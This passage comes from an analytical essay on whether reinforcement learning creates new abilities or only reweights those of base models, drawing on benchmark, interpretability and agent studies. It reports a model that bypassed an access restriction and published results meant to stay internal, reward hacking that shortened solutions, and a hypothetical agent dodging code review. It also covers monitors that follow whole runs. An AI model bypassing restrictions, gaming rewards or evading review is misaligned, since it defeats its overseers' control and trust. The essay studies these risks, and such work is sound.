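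Their explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues also started from base models without a separate fine-tuning stage, and their curves still crossed. The results may differ because Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, before many of those curves crossed. Another reason may be that some base models have already learned from worked solutions. Zhao and colleagues put such solutions directly into pretraining and saw pass@64 fall without any fine-tuning stage. They also point out that Qwen's developers have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics data used in pretraining.

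Some of Bansal and colleagues' gains may also come from learning the answer format. They rewarded the correct format during reinforcement learning, and their early base models needed eight worked examples in the prompt because they could not reliably follow instructions. Direct reinforcement learning was less effective on harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to pretraining increased the gains from reinforcement learning far more than enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters did.

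*PRISM* (2026) reports a similar dependence on earlier training across six model families. Most models still scored near zero on AIME after reinforcement learning if they had not been mid-trained first. In mid-trained models, reinforcement learning raised the average score on six benchmarks by 8 to 12 points, and one model, Granite-3.3, gradually began to solve practice problems that it had never solved at first.

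### Lucky guesses and lost variety

Pass@k can overstate what a base model can do because most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model whose wrong answers vary can therefore narrow the gap with a trained model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer.

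Guessing does not seem to explain most of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. They also removed AIME problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 looked similar. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

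Training can make a model's outputs less varied, which can make the model look less able than it is. Suppose a base model solves geometry problems half the time with coordinates and half the time with classical constructions, and some problems are practical to solve only by construction. If training makes it use coordinates every time, it will fail those problems in all 256 attempts. It might still produce a good construction when a prompt asks for one, but measuring pass@k with a fixed prompt wouldn't show this. Yue and colleagues tried sampling more randomly from the trained model until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. This helped a little, but the base model still did better with many attempts.

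### Small models and short training runs

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. Zhao and colleagues' models had at most 1 billion parameters, Bansal and colleagues' at most 4 billion, and Chen and colleagues' 7 billion. Wu and colleagues counted gained and lost problems in models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion. Reflection's Beam, by comparison, has about 500 billion. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a quick test on Qwen3-14B that cost about $3. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The drop in pass@64 could be a difference of one problem in 30.

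Larger models did not show a clear reversal. In Wu and colleagues' two comparisons at 14 billion parameters, the trained models solved 8 and 16 problems that the starting models had not, but in both cases failed on 23 that the starting models had solved. The gains were small partly because the starting models already solved most of the problems. Harder problems would give a trained model more opportunity to show a new ability.

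The training runs were also short compared with R1-Zero's, which used about 5.3 million attempts. Yue and colleagues' 450 updates used about 460,000, and Chen and colleagues' 20 passes used about 1.1 million. In both of these shorter experiments, pass@256 fell as training continued, and it might fall further with more training of the same kind. But in a longer run, researchers can also add harder problems as the model improves. Neither experiment tested this, because each used one fixed set of problems.

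### Tasks too long to sample

On tasks with many steps, researchers can rarely run enough attempts for this kind of test. If a model fails all n attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3/n. That bound is about 1.2% after 256 failures and 0.04% after 8,192. To show that a base model completes a task less than once in a million runs, as in the earlier 20-decision example, researchers would need about three million runs without a success.

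Tests of agents use far fewer attempts per task. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports three on SWE-bench Verified and eight on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. During 20 updates of reinforcement learning, one model's pass@8 on Terminal-Bench fell from 46% to 39%, about six tasks. A version with additional mid-training showed no such fall. But eight failures on a task are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, so these results can't establish whether a task was beyond the model's ability. If each run cost a dollar, running each of the 89 tasks three million times would cost about $270 million.

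Pass@k also doesn't count the failures that come before a success. In mathematics, those failures waste only computing time, if something can pick out the correct answer. An agent that sends messages or changes files acts in every run, including the failed ones, so how often it uses a strategy matters as much as whether it can. On hard graph coloring, ProRL and its starting model have equal scores at 2,048 attempts, but with one attempt the starting model fails 88% of the time and ProRL fails 4%.

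## Whether a small change to the model means a small change in conduct

Some arguments for amplification are based on what happens inside the model rather than on which problems it can solve. An outcome reward provides very little information, and training barely changes most parameters, so it may seem that conduct can't change much either.

### How little an outcome reward provides

Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning provide per token. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. During most of pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit for a whole trajectory. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token if the trajectory is 10,000 tokens long, and at most 0.000001 if it is a million, as it might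 be on a long agent task.

A success-or-failure result provides 1 bit of information only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the average result provides only about 0.011 bits, because nearly every result is an expected failure.

The AI company Thinking Machines makes a similar count in *LoRA Without Regret*. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. At Ord's 3 bits per token, pretraining on 10 trillion tokens offers about 30 trillion bits.

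Ord warns that these figures are upper limits, and that a bit's value depends on what information it carries. Information about whether a model succeeded at a task is nearly always useful, but the exact wording of a hasty internet comment seldom is. He guesses that reinforcement learning can still teach narrow skills in great depth, but that models will pick up fewer unexpected abilities outside the tasks they train on.

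### Bits of selection

Byrnes uses estimates like these to support his view that models owe most of their abilities to imitation. He suggests that reinforcement learning might provide only 0.01% of the information even if it took half of all training compute. He also counts "bits of selection", the number of times training doubles the probability of success. In a made-up example, imitation raises the success rate on some task from about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.1%, which takes 322 doublings. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%, which takes about 10 more.

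Byrnes still considers reinforcement learning important, and he calls the difference between 0.1% and 90% a big deal in practice. He also doesn't find the small number reassuring. He thinks training on rewards pushes models toward the ruthless pursuit of a high score, so he expects it to dilute the niceness they get from human text. If a comparatively small amount of this training already causes obvious problems, he considers that a bad sign for models that will get much more.

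The number of bits that reinforcement learning contributes depends on the task. In the earlier example of 20 steps, where the success rate of each step rises from 10% to 95%, it contributes 65 bits rather than 10. Byrnes answers that a model acting at random would also be far less likely to complete a longer task, so the number of bits from imitation grows too.

Bits of selection measure how precisely training has specified a behavior, not how much later conduct depends on it. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally likely dispositions toward its work, picks one at the start of each run and keeps to it. One disposition might be to report every failed test, and another to hide failures. If training makes the model pick the same one every time, the KL divergence is at most 10 bits (6.9 nats), whether the run has 100 tokens or 100,000. Over 100,000 tokens, that averages 0.0001 bits per token, but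 the disposition can affect every decision in the run.

Most of the 322 bits presumably go toward abilities that any competent agent needs, such as writing grammatical sentences and code that runs, whether it reports failed tests or hides them. Imitation could therefore supply 97% of the bits while reinforcement learning determines which of the two the agent does.

Byrnes's count does support the narrower conclusion that ten bits can select a disposition the model already has but are too few to specify an intricate new one. If all 1,000 dispositions resemble those of human writers, the selected one will too. However, training continues after the first selection. R1-Zero's 5.3 million bits would be enough, in principle, for 530,000 selections of this size, each starting from the model that the earlier ones produced. The real number must be far lower, since many rewards repeat information from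 earlier ones.

### Why so few bits are enough

Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why reinforcement learning works so well with so little information. Millidge notes that it can produce strong gains within ten updates, which is practically impossible in pretraining. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts gives it information at every token but usually works less well than reinforcement learning.

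Millidge's answer, which he calls speculative, is that most of the bits in pretraining improve the prediction of words that hardly affect whether a task succeeds, so for that task they are mostly noise. A reward provides a single bit, but that bit indicates whether the task succeeded. A few such bits are enough when the base model is already close to succeeding, though not to learn a language from scratch. He thinks this is why developers rely on mid-training, which makes the desired behavior common enough to earn rewards and leaves less for reinforcement learning to change.

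Millidge assumes, for the sake of argument, that the reward captures exactly what developers want. When it doesn't, training still optimizes the score just as precisely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a model's solutions to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while its reward stayed high, because the model had learned to write only the answer. On other problems it still wrote solutions of normal length.

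### Sparse and low-rank updates

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the parameters of published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters stayed effectively the same, depending on the model, with 86% for R1-Zero. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

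Rounding explains much of this. Developers usually store parameters in bfloat16, a low-precision number format. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a stored parameter doesn't move until the change reaches about 1/256 of its value. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, a parameter of 0.5 might need about 650 updates in the same direction before its stored value changes. The training software keeps a more precise copy, where the small changes add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that about 99% of the stored parameters look unchanged each time the two copies are synchronized, although nearly all parameters in the precise copy can change.

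Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the measurement with a test designed for this format and found that between 36% and 92% of parameters had not changed. The lowest figures, 36% and 38%, came from two versions of the long-trained ProRL model. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, but they don't attribute all of it to rounding. Separate runs from the same starting model tended to change the same regions of the network, even with different data and algorithms, so the pretrained model seems to influence where the changes occur.

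An update can also be small in rank. A network stores most of its parameters in matrices, and the rank of an update to a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it changes the matrix's output. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the strongest direction of each update, scaled it up to the size of the full update and added it to the base model. The resulting model averaged about 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy on reasoning benchmarks.

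The 99% is a share of the trained model's accuracy, not of its improvement over the base model. If a base model scores 60% and the trained model 80%, a score of 79.2% represents 96% of the gain. The directions left out may also affect behavior that the benchmarks didn't measure. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates they examined had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, so there were many such directions, even if most were weak.

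Training can also work when developers restrict it to a small update from the start. Thinking Machines froze the original matrices and trained only a rank-1 addition to each. On mathematics problems, this worked as well as training every parameter, and both versions developed backtracking and self-verification.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further and trained only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, using fixed random matrices to spread their effect across the network. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school math problems from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of 13 numbers raised it only to 83%. Their explanation, which is close to Millidge's, is that a reward helps training separate the features of an answer that matter from those that don't, whereas in a worked solution all features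 appear equally important.

A 26-byte update can't contain a method for solving arithmetic problems, so the model must have had nearly everything it needed already. This is good evidence for amplification, at least on easy problems. Larger updates helped more on harder problems. Training 392 parameters of a Qwen model specialized in mathematics raised its average score across six benchmarks from 37% to 53%, while training all the model's parameters raised it to 60%.

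The same experiment shows that the size of an update is a poor measure of its effects. A rough calculation helps show why. Suppose a model chooses between two actions by comparing their scores, and the difference between the scores is a sum of 4,096 internal values, each multiplied by a parameter. If every value is 1 or −1, and training shifts each parameter by 0.001 in whichever direction favors the first action, the difference grows by about 4.1, which raises the probability of the first action from 50% to 98.4%. The same shift at all 20 decisions of the earlier example would raise the success rate from one in a million to about 72%. Millidge similarly notes that a small change in parameters can mean a large change in policy, especially in large models.

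### Knowing how and knowing when

Researchers can also look for new skills in the network's internal activity. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the trained model's performance by steering the base model.

They first used a sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting an intermediate goal. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few recurring patterns, called features. For each category, they then searched for a vector they could add to the base model's internal activity to make that model continue as the trained model would.

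In the combined system, the base model writes the text while the trained model processes the same text. The system intervenes only when the two models prefer different next tokens. It then uses the trained model's internal activity to choose a category and adds the matching vector to the base model. For models trained with reinforcement learning, this happened at about 5% to 12% of tokens.

Across three mathematics benchmarks, the steered base models recovered on average about 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning. For models distilled from R1, they recovered only 11% of the gain. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation installs new ones. Their results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, show that the share varied a good deal with model size:

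| Model size | Base model | Steered base model | After reinforcement learning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 27% | 36% | 37% | 95% |
| 1.5 billion | 39% | 55% | 59% | 83% |
| 7 billion | 64% | 76% | 88% | 50% |
| 32 billion | 61% | 82% | 96% | 60% |

The largest steered model still failed on 18% of the problems, compared with 4% for the trained one. Steering may have missed the rest of the gain because the base model lacks some of the mechanisms, because a few fixed vectors can't coordinate longer stretches of reasoning, or because the vectors were imperfect. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility for the distilled models, where steering missed most of the gain.

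Both the vectors and their timing mattered. With randomly chosen categories, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in the two models tested. With steering at random positions, the smaller model did worse than its base model, and the larger one recovered 28%. But the trained model, using all its parameters, supplied the timing throughout. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the base model can carry out many of the steps, but it provides no evidence that the rule for choosing among them is simple or existed before training.

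A policy chooses among steps. With ten familiar skills and 20 occasions to use one, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and training can make a few of them common. An agent that can edit files, run tests and delete backups uses the same skills whether it deletes the backups after the tests pass or before it has run any. In a long task, a good choice at step 200 may depend on a failure at step 12, so a rule about when to use each skill is already a long-horizon strategy.

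Byrnes accepts roughly this picture as a default. He adds that the rules for when to press on, backtrack or change approach depend on the domain, and that models can't learn them well by imitation. If he is right, a model learns the individual steps from human text but much of the strategy from reinforcement learning, so the text is a weaker guide to what the model will do over a long run.

### Steering toward the right format

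Du and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the internal activity of a base model and all its later checkpoints, so that they could follow each feature through training without its meaning changing. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained for 600 updates on mathematics problems. The features that grew most corresponded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the symbols that mark off formulas. They report that adding these features to the base model's activity recovered around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

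Most of that gain was a matter of format. The reward required a correct answer inside particular tags, which the base model usually left out. In the main comparison, steering did at least as well as training:

| Measure | Base model | Steered base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the required format | 5% | 19% | 18% |
| Correct answer in any format | 28% | 33% | 31% |
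| Required format used | 9% | 60% | 53% |

Training hardly changed how often the model reached the right answer, so this comparison can't be used to study how it learns to reason better. When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 updates with a constant learning rate, the share of correct answers, in any format, rose from 30% to 41%.

They also found a set of features that did matter for arithmetic. Removing it from a trained model lowered accuracy on grade-school problems from 36% to 24%, while removing a set of formatting features changed almost nothing. Yet holding the arithmetic features at a fixed strength in a base model raised accuracy by only 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. These features stayed active while the trained model wrote its solution, but gradually faded in the base model. Training seems to have taught the model to keep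 up a computation it could already start, which could matter a great deal on a long task.

The method could have missed other changes, because the autoencoder left about half of the variation in the model's activity unexplained and the main measurements covered only the last token of the prompt, before the model started its solution. The tests that removed features were inconclusive in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

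### What would show a new mechanism

A failure to steer the base model doesn't prove that training created something new, because a better steering method might succeed. Finding a part of the trained network that the new behavior depends on, with no counterpart in the base model, would be stronger evidence. Researchers would have to show that removing this part eliminates the behavior, that transplanting it into the base model produces the behavior, and that neither prompts nor a thorough search for steering vectors can produce it without the transplant.

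The arithmetic features that Du and colleagues found don't meet this standard, since they were active in the base model too. Whatever keeps them active in the trained model might meet it, but nobody has isolated the cause yet. A good place to look would be a small model with fully known pretraining data, like the one in which Abdulsalam and colleagues saw shortcuts emerge. Researchers could compare the network before and after the shortcuts appeared and rule out copying from the pretraining data.

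Conduct could change a great deal even without a new mechanism. If training connects an existing feature that detects errors to an existing tendency to start over, the model may continue after failures that used to end its runs.

### Readable reasoning

Byrnes also treats the readability of models' reasoning as evidence that reinforcement learning has had a limited effect on them. Imitation produces readable text, but the reward generally doesn't depend on whether people can follow the reasoning, so he would expect enough reinforcement learning to make the text more efficient and less readable. Current models' reasoning can be odd, but it is much closer to ordinary language than to random tokens. Byrnes grants that a model can use some new abstractions while its reasoning stays readable, but denies that training could transform the model completely without making the text hard to follow.

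Readable text is reasonable evidence that training hasn't completely transformed the model, but it is weaker evidence about the model's strategy. Under Reflection's equation for the growth of behaviors, training can greatly change the decisions that affect the score while wording that hardly affects it stays close to human writing. So the text may be readable partly because training put little pressure on the wording.

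Readable text can also describe an unfamiliar strategy. Go players could write down AlphaGo's move 37 in the same notation as any other move, which didn't show how unusual it was. An agent might similarly write "I'll split this change into smaller parts" and, many steps later, "this part is small enough to skip review". Programmers often have good reasons to do either, so someone who read the sentences separately might not notice that the agent had found a way to get a large change accepted without review.

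## What has been observed in agents trained on long tasks

On mathematics problems, base models usually overtake their trained versions when both get enough attempts. A few researchers have run similar comparisons on agents, which act over many turns and see the result of each action. In those comparisons, the trained models have mostly stayed ahead.

### Many attempts at tasks with tools

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The agents found paths across a grid, revised programs after seeing test results, called software tools, queried databases and worked at a command line, with 10 to 70 turns depending on the task. The trained models outperformed the starting models with up to 128 attempts per task, under all three training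 algorithms used. Qwen's developers had already trained the starting models to follow instructions and reason, so the comparison measures only what further reinforcement learning added.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a search agent with 1,000 updates on 200 questions. The hardest questions needed two searches in order, such as finding out who directed a film and then finding the director's nationality. On 100 such questions, the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 36% with one attempt and the trained agent scored 34%. With 64 attempts, the starting model solved 77 questions and the trained agent solved 81.

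The trained agent solved five questions that the starting model failed, and failed one that the starting model solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Including the questions that needed two independent searches brings the total to ten gains and two losses, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the trained agent can solve problems the starting model could not solve with any number of attempts. But a model that fails 64 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 4.6%.

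The gain has also been explained as reweighting. The trained agent produced about 46 different search sequences in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the starting model. Its reasoning about the results was less likely under the starting model than its searches were. A copy fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same 200 questions produced only 15 different sequences and solved 73 of the two-step questions.

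Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a far larger model, trained for the company's programming tool. The model's average score and its best score across several attempts both rose throughout reinforcement learning. Ideal reweighting of a fixed set of solutions would also raise both scores, since Wu and colleagues proved that it never lowers pass@k, so the increases don't by themselves establish Cursor's view that training did more than reweight. They do show that a long training run need not reduce the range of problems a model can solve. Cursor never trained on the same problem twice and favored harder problems later in the run, which may have prevented the losses that Chen and colleagues saw with a fixed set of problems.

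### Recovering from errors

Zhu and colleagues tested whether an agent improves on long tasks because it makes fewer mistakes at each step, which would be the simplest explanation since errors multiply over a long task. They put the 4-billion-parameter model in the same situations before and after training and scored 16 possible next actions from each version. The trained version chose better actions in only 47% of the programming situations and 43% of the grid situations.

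The results reversed after the researchers inserted errors, either by making a bad move on the grid or by having a weaker model damage the program. The trained version then chose better actions in about two-thirds of cases. When both versions continued from these errors to the end of the task, the trained one succeeded in 38.5% of programming runs, up from 22.9% before training, and in 51.3% of grid runs, up from 38.6%. It also corrected 41% of failed tool calls in its next action, up from 27%.

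The model therefore had less of an advantage when it had little time to recover. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model solved a task at least once in eight attempts, before and after training with GRPO:

| Task | Maximum turns | A quarter of the turns | All the turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 70 | 34% → 32% | 59% → 78% |
| Programming | 10 | 43% → 32% | 57% → 67% |
| Tool calls | 24 | 5% → 4% | 38% → 45% |
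| Database queries | 10 | 30% → 27% | 41% → 49% |

The trained version did worse with few turns, even though the prompt stated how many turns each model had left. During training, a poor first attempt didn't lower the reward if the model fixed it later, because the reward depended only on the final result. When Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during training, the model beat its starting version on all four tasks with a quarter of the turns, and it did at least as well as the ordinary trained version with the full number. So reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make early actions worse, but it can when the training tasks allow plenty of time for repairs.

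On command-line tasks, the trained model's actions were nearly as likely under the starting model as the starting model's own, with an average surprise of 12.2 nats per action compared with 10.3. But a whole successful run by the trained model was about 228 nats more likely under the trained model than under the starting one, a factor of about 10⁹⁹. The difference was still large among runs of similar length.

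This result shows small changes adding up over real agent runs. It doesn't mean the starting model would need 10⁹⁹ attempts to succeed, because the 228 nats include changes in wording and the starting model completed some of the tasks in its own way.

### Checking and finishing the work

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an openly available model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming and command-line tasks. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the work passed, but in programming tasks it fell to zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. After 216 updates, the model improved on all six benchmarks they tested. On DeepSWE, where the tasks are to add features to existing software, its success rate rose from 31% to 43%. On SWE-Marathon, where the tasks are to build complete systems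 that could take an expert up to 400 hours, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1, a gain too small to be statistically significant on its own.

Mehta and colleagues read runs of the starting and trained models on the same tasks to see what had changed. The starting model often overlooked a requirement, tested only the cases its code already handled, broke existing features or relied on an assumption it hadn't checked. The trained model avoided these mistakes on the tasks it newly solved. In one SWE-Marathon task, it had to write a program to decompress files but had no working version to compare with. Although the training tasks included no compressors, it first wrote one so that it could create test files and check that its decompressor recovered the originals.

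These examples show how the trained model succeeded, but not how often its habits changed, because most of the analysis focused on tasks it newly solved. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks.

Much of the improvement may have come from finishing work that the starting model nearly completed. On DeepSWE, the starting model's median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. This supports the amplification view. Each result also comes from single attempts, so the starting model might have solved many of the same tasks with a few more tries. Even so, passing the remaining tests makes a large difference to a user who asked for a working feature.

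The trained model also needed fewer steps, and its median on DeepSWE fell from 150 to 98, while Zhu and colleagues' agents needed many turns to benefit from their training. A likely reason is that Zhu and colleagues' programming agents saw test results after each attempt and could revise their work, whereas the tests in Mehta and colleagues' tasks were hidden, so checking carefully before submission helped. The models also differed greatly in size, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, predicting a trained agent's habits from the pretraining text is risky without knowing which habits its training tasks rewarded.

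Cursor trained Composer 2 to handle tasks too long for the model to read all at once. The model summarized its progress and continued from the summary, sometimes several times in one run. The final reward applied to the summaries as well as the work, so training favored summaries that kept the information needed later. The model also developed unwanted habits, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using the command line for everything, and Cursor sometimes added rewards to discourage them.

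### Time horizons before and after reasoning models

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In 2025, a commenter in the debate about Yue and colleagues' paper recalculated the time horizons of GPT-4 and o1, counting a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and o1 was its first model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before answering.

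| | GPT-4 | o1 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 minutes | 39 minutes | 7.8 times |
| Eight attempts | 24 minutes | 151 minutes | 6.3 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the models' horizon with eight attempts grew about 90% as much as their horizon with one. The commenter would have expected it to grow barely half as much if reinforcement learning had only made models more reliable at tasks they could already solve in a few attempts. GPT-4 with eight attempts still had a shorter horizon than o1 with one.

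The commenter acknowledged that this was an early, rough check. o1 was not made by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4, so better pretraining could explain part of the growth. Eight attempts are also too few to reveal GPT-4's rarer strategies.

METR, the source of these measurements, still usually makes eight attempts per task. Its set contains about 230 tasks from about 80 families (METR, 2026). This is enough to estimate a model's average success rate but not to find out what the model could do in hundreds of attempts.

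Newer models work on much longer tasks, and their horizons have become harder to measure. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted runs with flagged behavior as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The figures are also only for the finished model, so they don't show how much of its horizon came from reinforcement learning.

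### A model that kept trying

Longer runs also give a model more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods and tested internally. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in mathematics. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one internal test, it bypassed a restriction on outside access and published results that it had been told to share only within the company.

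OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed these problems. Short tests can miss them. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of taking a serious unwanted action in each hour of work. Two hundred one-hour tests would find nothing about 82% of the time, but a single 100-hour run would have a 9.5% chance of including such an action. The real risk is probably not constant from hour to hour, since a model may only do something unwanted after several ordinary approaches have failed, and short tests might never reach that point.

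OpenAI also found that checking one action at a time was not enough, because a series of acceptable steps could lead to an outcome that nobody would approve. It paused access to the model, built new evaluations from the observed failures, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can stop it. The model had been worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and training it to retain them helped it stay within its limits for longer.

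OpenAI repeated a small set of the earlier tasks with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity and then restored limited access. By July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

This is a company's account of its own model, and it gives no failure rates or comparison with the base model. It doesn't establish which stage of training made the model persistent, but it is a real example of persistence taking a model into situations that earlier models seldom reached.

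### Attributing long achievements to reinforcement learning

Even with ordinary coding agents, researchers often can't say how much reinforcement learning contributed, because many agents first learn from another model's solutions. *SWE-Master* (2026) lists two agents built on Qwen3-32B. One used only reinforcement learning and solved 39.4% of SWE-bench Verified, while the other also learned from examples and solved 54.6%. The two agents used different software to connect the model to its tools, so the difference can't be credited to the examples alone. *SWE-Universe* (2026) gives a fairly direct comparison of one model before and after reinforcement learning. Training with up to 200 turns per task raised Qwen3-30B-A3B from about 32% to 42% on a set of software problems in several programming languages.

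In *SciLENS*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning more carefully for an agent that searches scientific papers. They gave the same tools to the starting model, a version fine-tuned on about 20,000 runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, and a version that then went through reinforcement learning. On two benchmarks they built, fine-tuning closed most of the gap and reinforcement learning added a further improvement. However, DeepSeek had trained V3.2 with reinforcement learning, so the agent may have learned some of the effects of that training by imitating V3.2's runs.

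The most impressive results are the hardest to attribute. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. No base model is known to have done anything comparable.

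Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that can be tested reliably. That forecast is more convincing if the proof came mainly from training and search with a reliable checker than if it depended heavily on Alpöge's guidance.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function, and mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them lie where it predicts. In August 2026, Claude raised this figure to 67.2%. Anthropic credits the decades of research by mathematicians that the model built on. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of itself do the checking, while the people involved did little more than encourage it to continue. Pretraining presumably supplied much of the mathematics,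 and reinforcement learning may have taught the model to persist and check its work. The software that coordinated the copies, the large search and the human encouragement could also have contributed.

To separate these contributions, researchers would need to compare four versions of the same pretrained model: the base model, one taught only how to use the tools, one that had also learned from worked examples, and one that had then gone through reinforcement learning. The second version is needed because the base model might fail just by writing commands in the wrong format. Each version should get the same computing budget and the same human messages, fixed in advance, and be tested both alone and with the full search software. The test would also need many problems of varying difficulty, since one famous proof is only a single case.

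Even then, there might be no single share of the credit to give to reinforcement learning, because its contribution could depend on the search software. Suppose the version trained only to use tools solves 1% of the problems alone and 4% with the software, while the version with reinforcement learning solves 5% alone and 60% with it. Reinforcement learning then adds 4 percentage points without the software and 56 with it. A model that can judge which ideas are worth pursuing benefits much more from a large search than one that can't.

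Outside researchers usually can't make this comparison because companies rarely release the base models behind their leading systems. The likely reasons are that a competitor could use a base model as the starting point for its own training, that a model without safety training is easier to misuse, and that few customers want a model that doesn't reliably follow instructions. DeepSeek did publish both R1-Zero and its base model, but it trained R1-Zero mainly on problems with a single answer rather than on long tasks with tools.

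A public base model might not settle the question either. Developers increasingly include solutions written by other models in pretraining or mid-training data, and reinforcement learning may have shaped the models that wrote them. A base model could then already use strategies that first became common through reinforcement learning in an earlier model, and researchers comparing it before and after its own reinforcement learning would attribute those strategies to pretraining.

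## Whether staying close to the pretrained model limits harm

One version of the claim that a trained model is about as safe as its base model is true and has a short proof. If training makes no trajectory more than M times as likely, the trained model does at most M times as much harm on average as the base model.

Let P₀(τ) and P(τ) be the probabilities of a trajectory τ before and after training, and let harm(τ) be the damage it does, which can be zero but not negative. Then

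expected harm after training = Σ P(τ) · harm(τ) ≤ Σ M · P₀(τ) · harm(τ)

= M · (expected harm before training)

The result holds even if the reward is badly flawed and nobody has listed the possible harms. But the comparison is with a base model that has the same prompts, tools and permissions as the trained one, not with one that only writes text for someone to read.

### Quantilizers

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor proved this bound for a kind of agent she called a quantilizer. An ordinary optimizing agent picks the action with the highest expected score, however strange. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring 10% of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take. No action becomes more than 10 times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most 10 times as high, according to *New paper* (2015), an announcement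 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked. Best-of-n sampling has the same kind of guarantee, with M equal to n.

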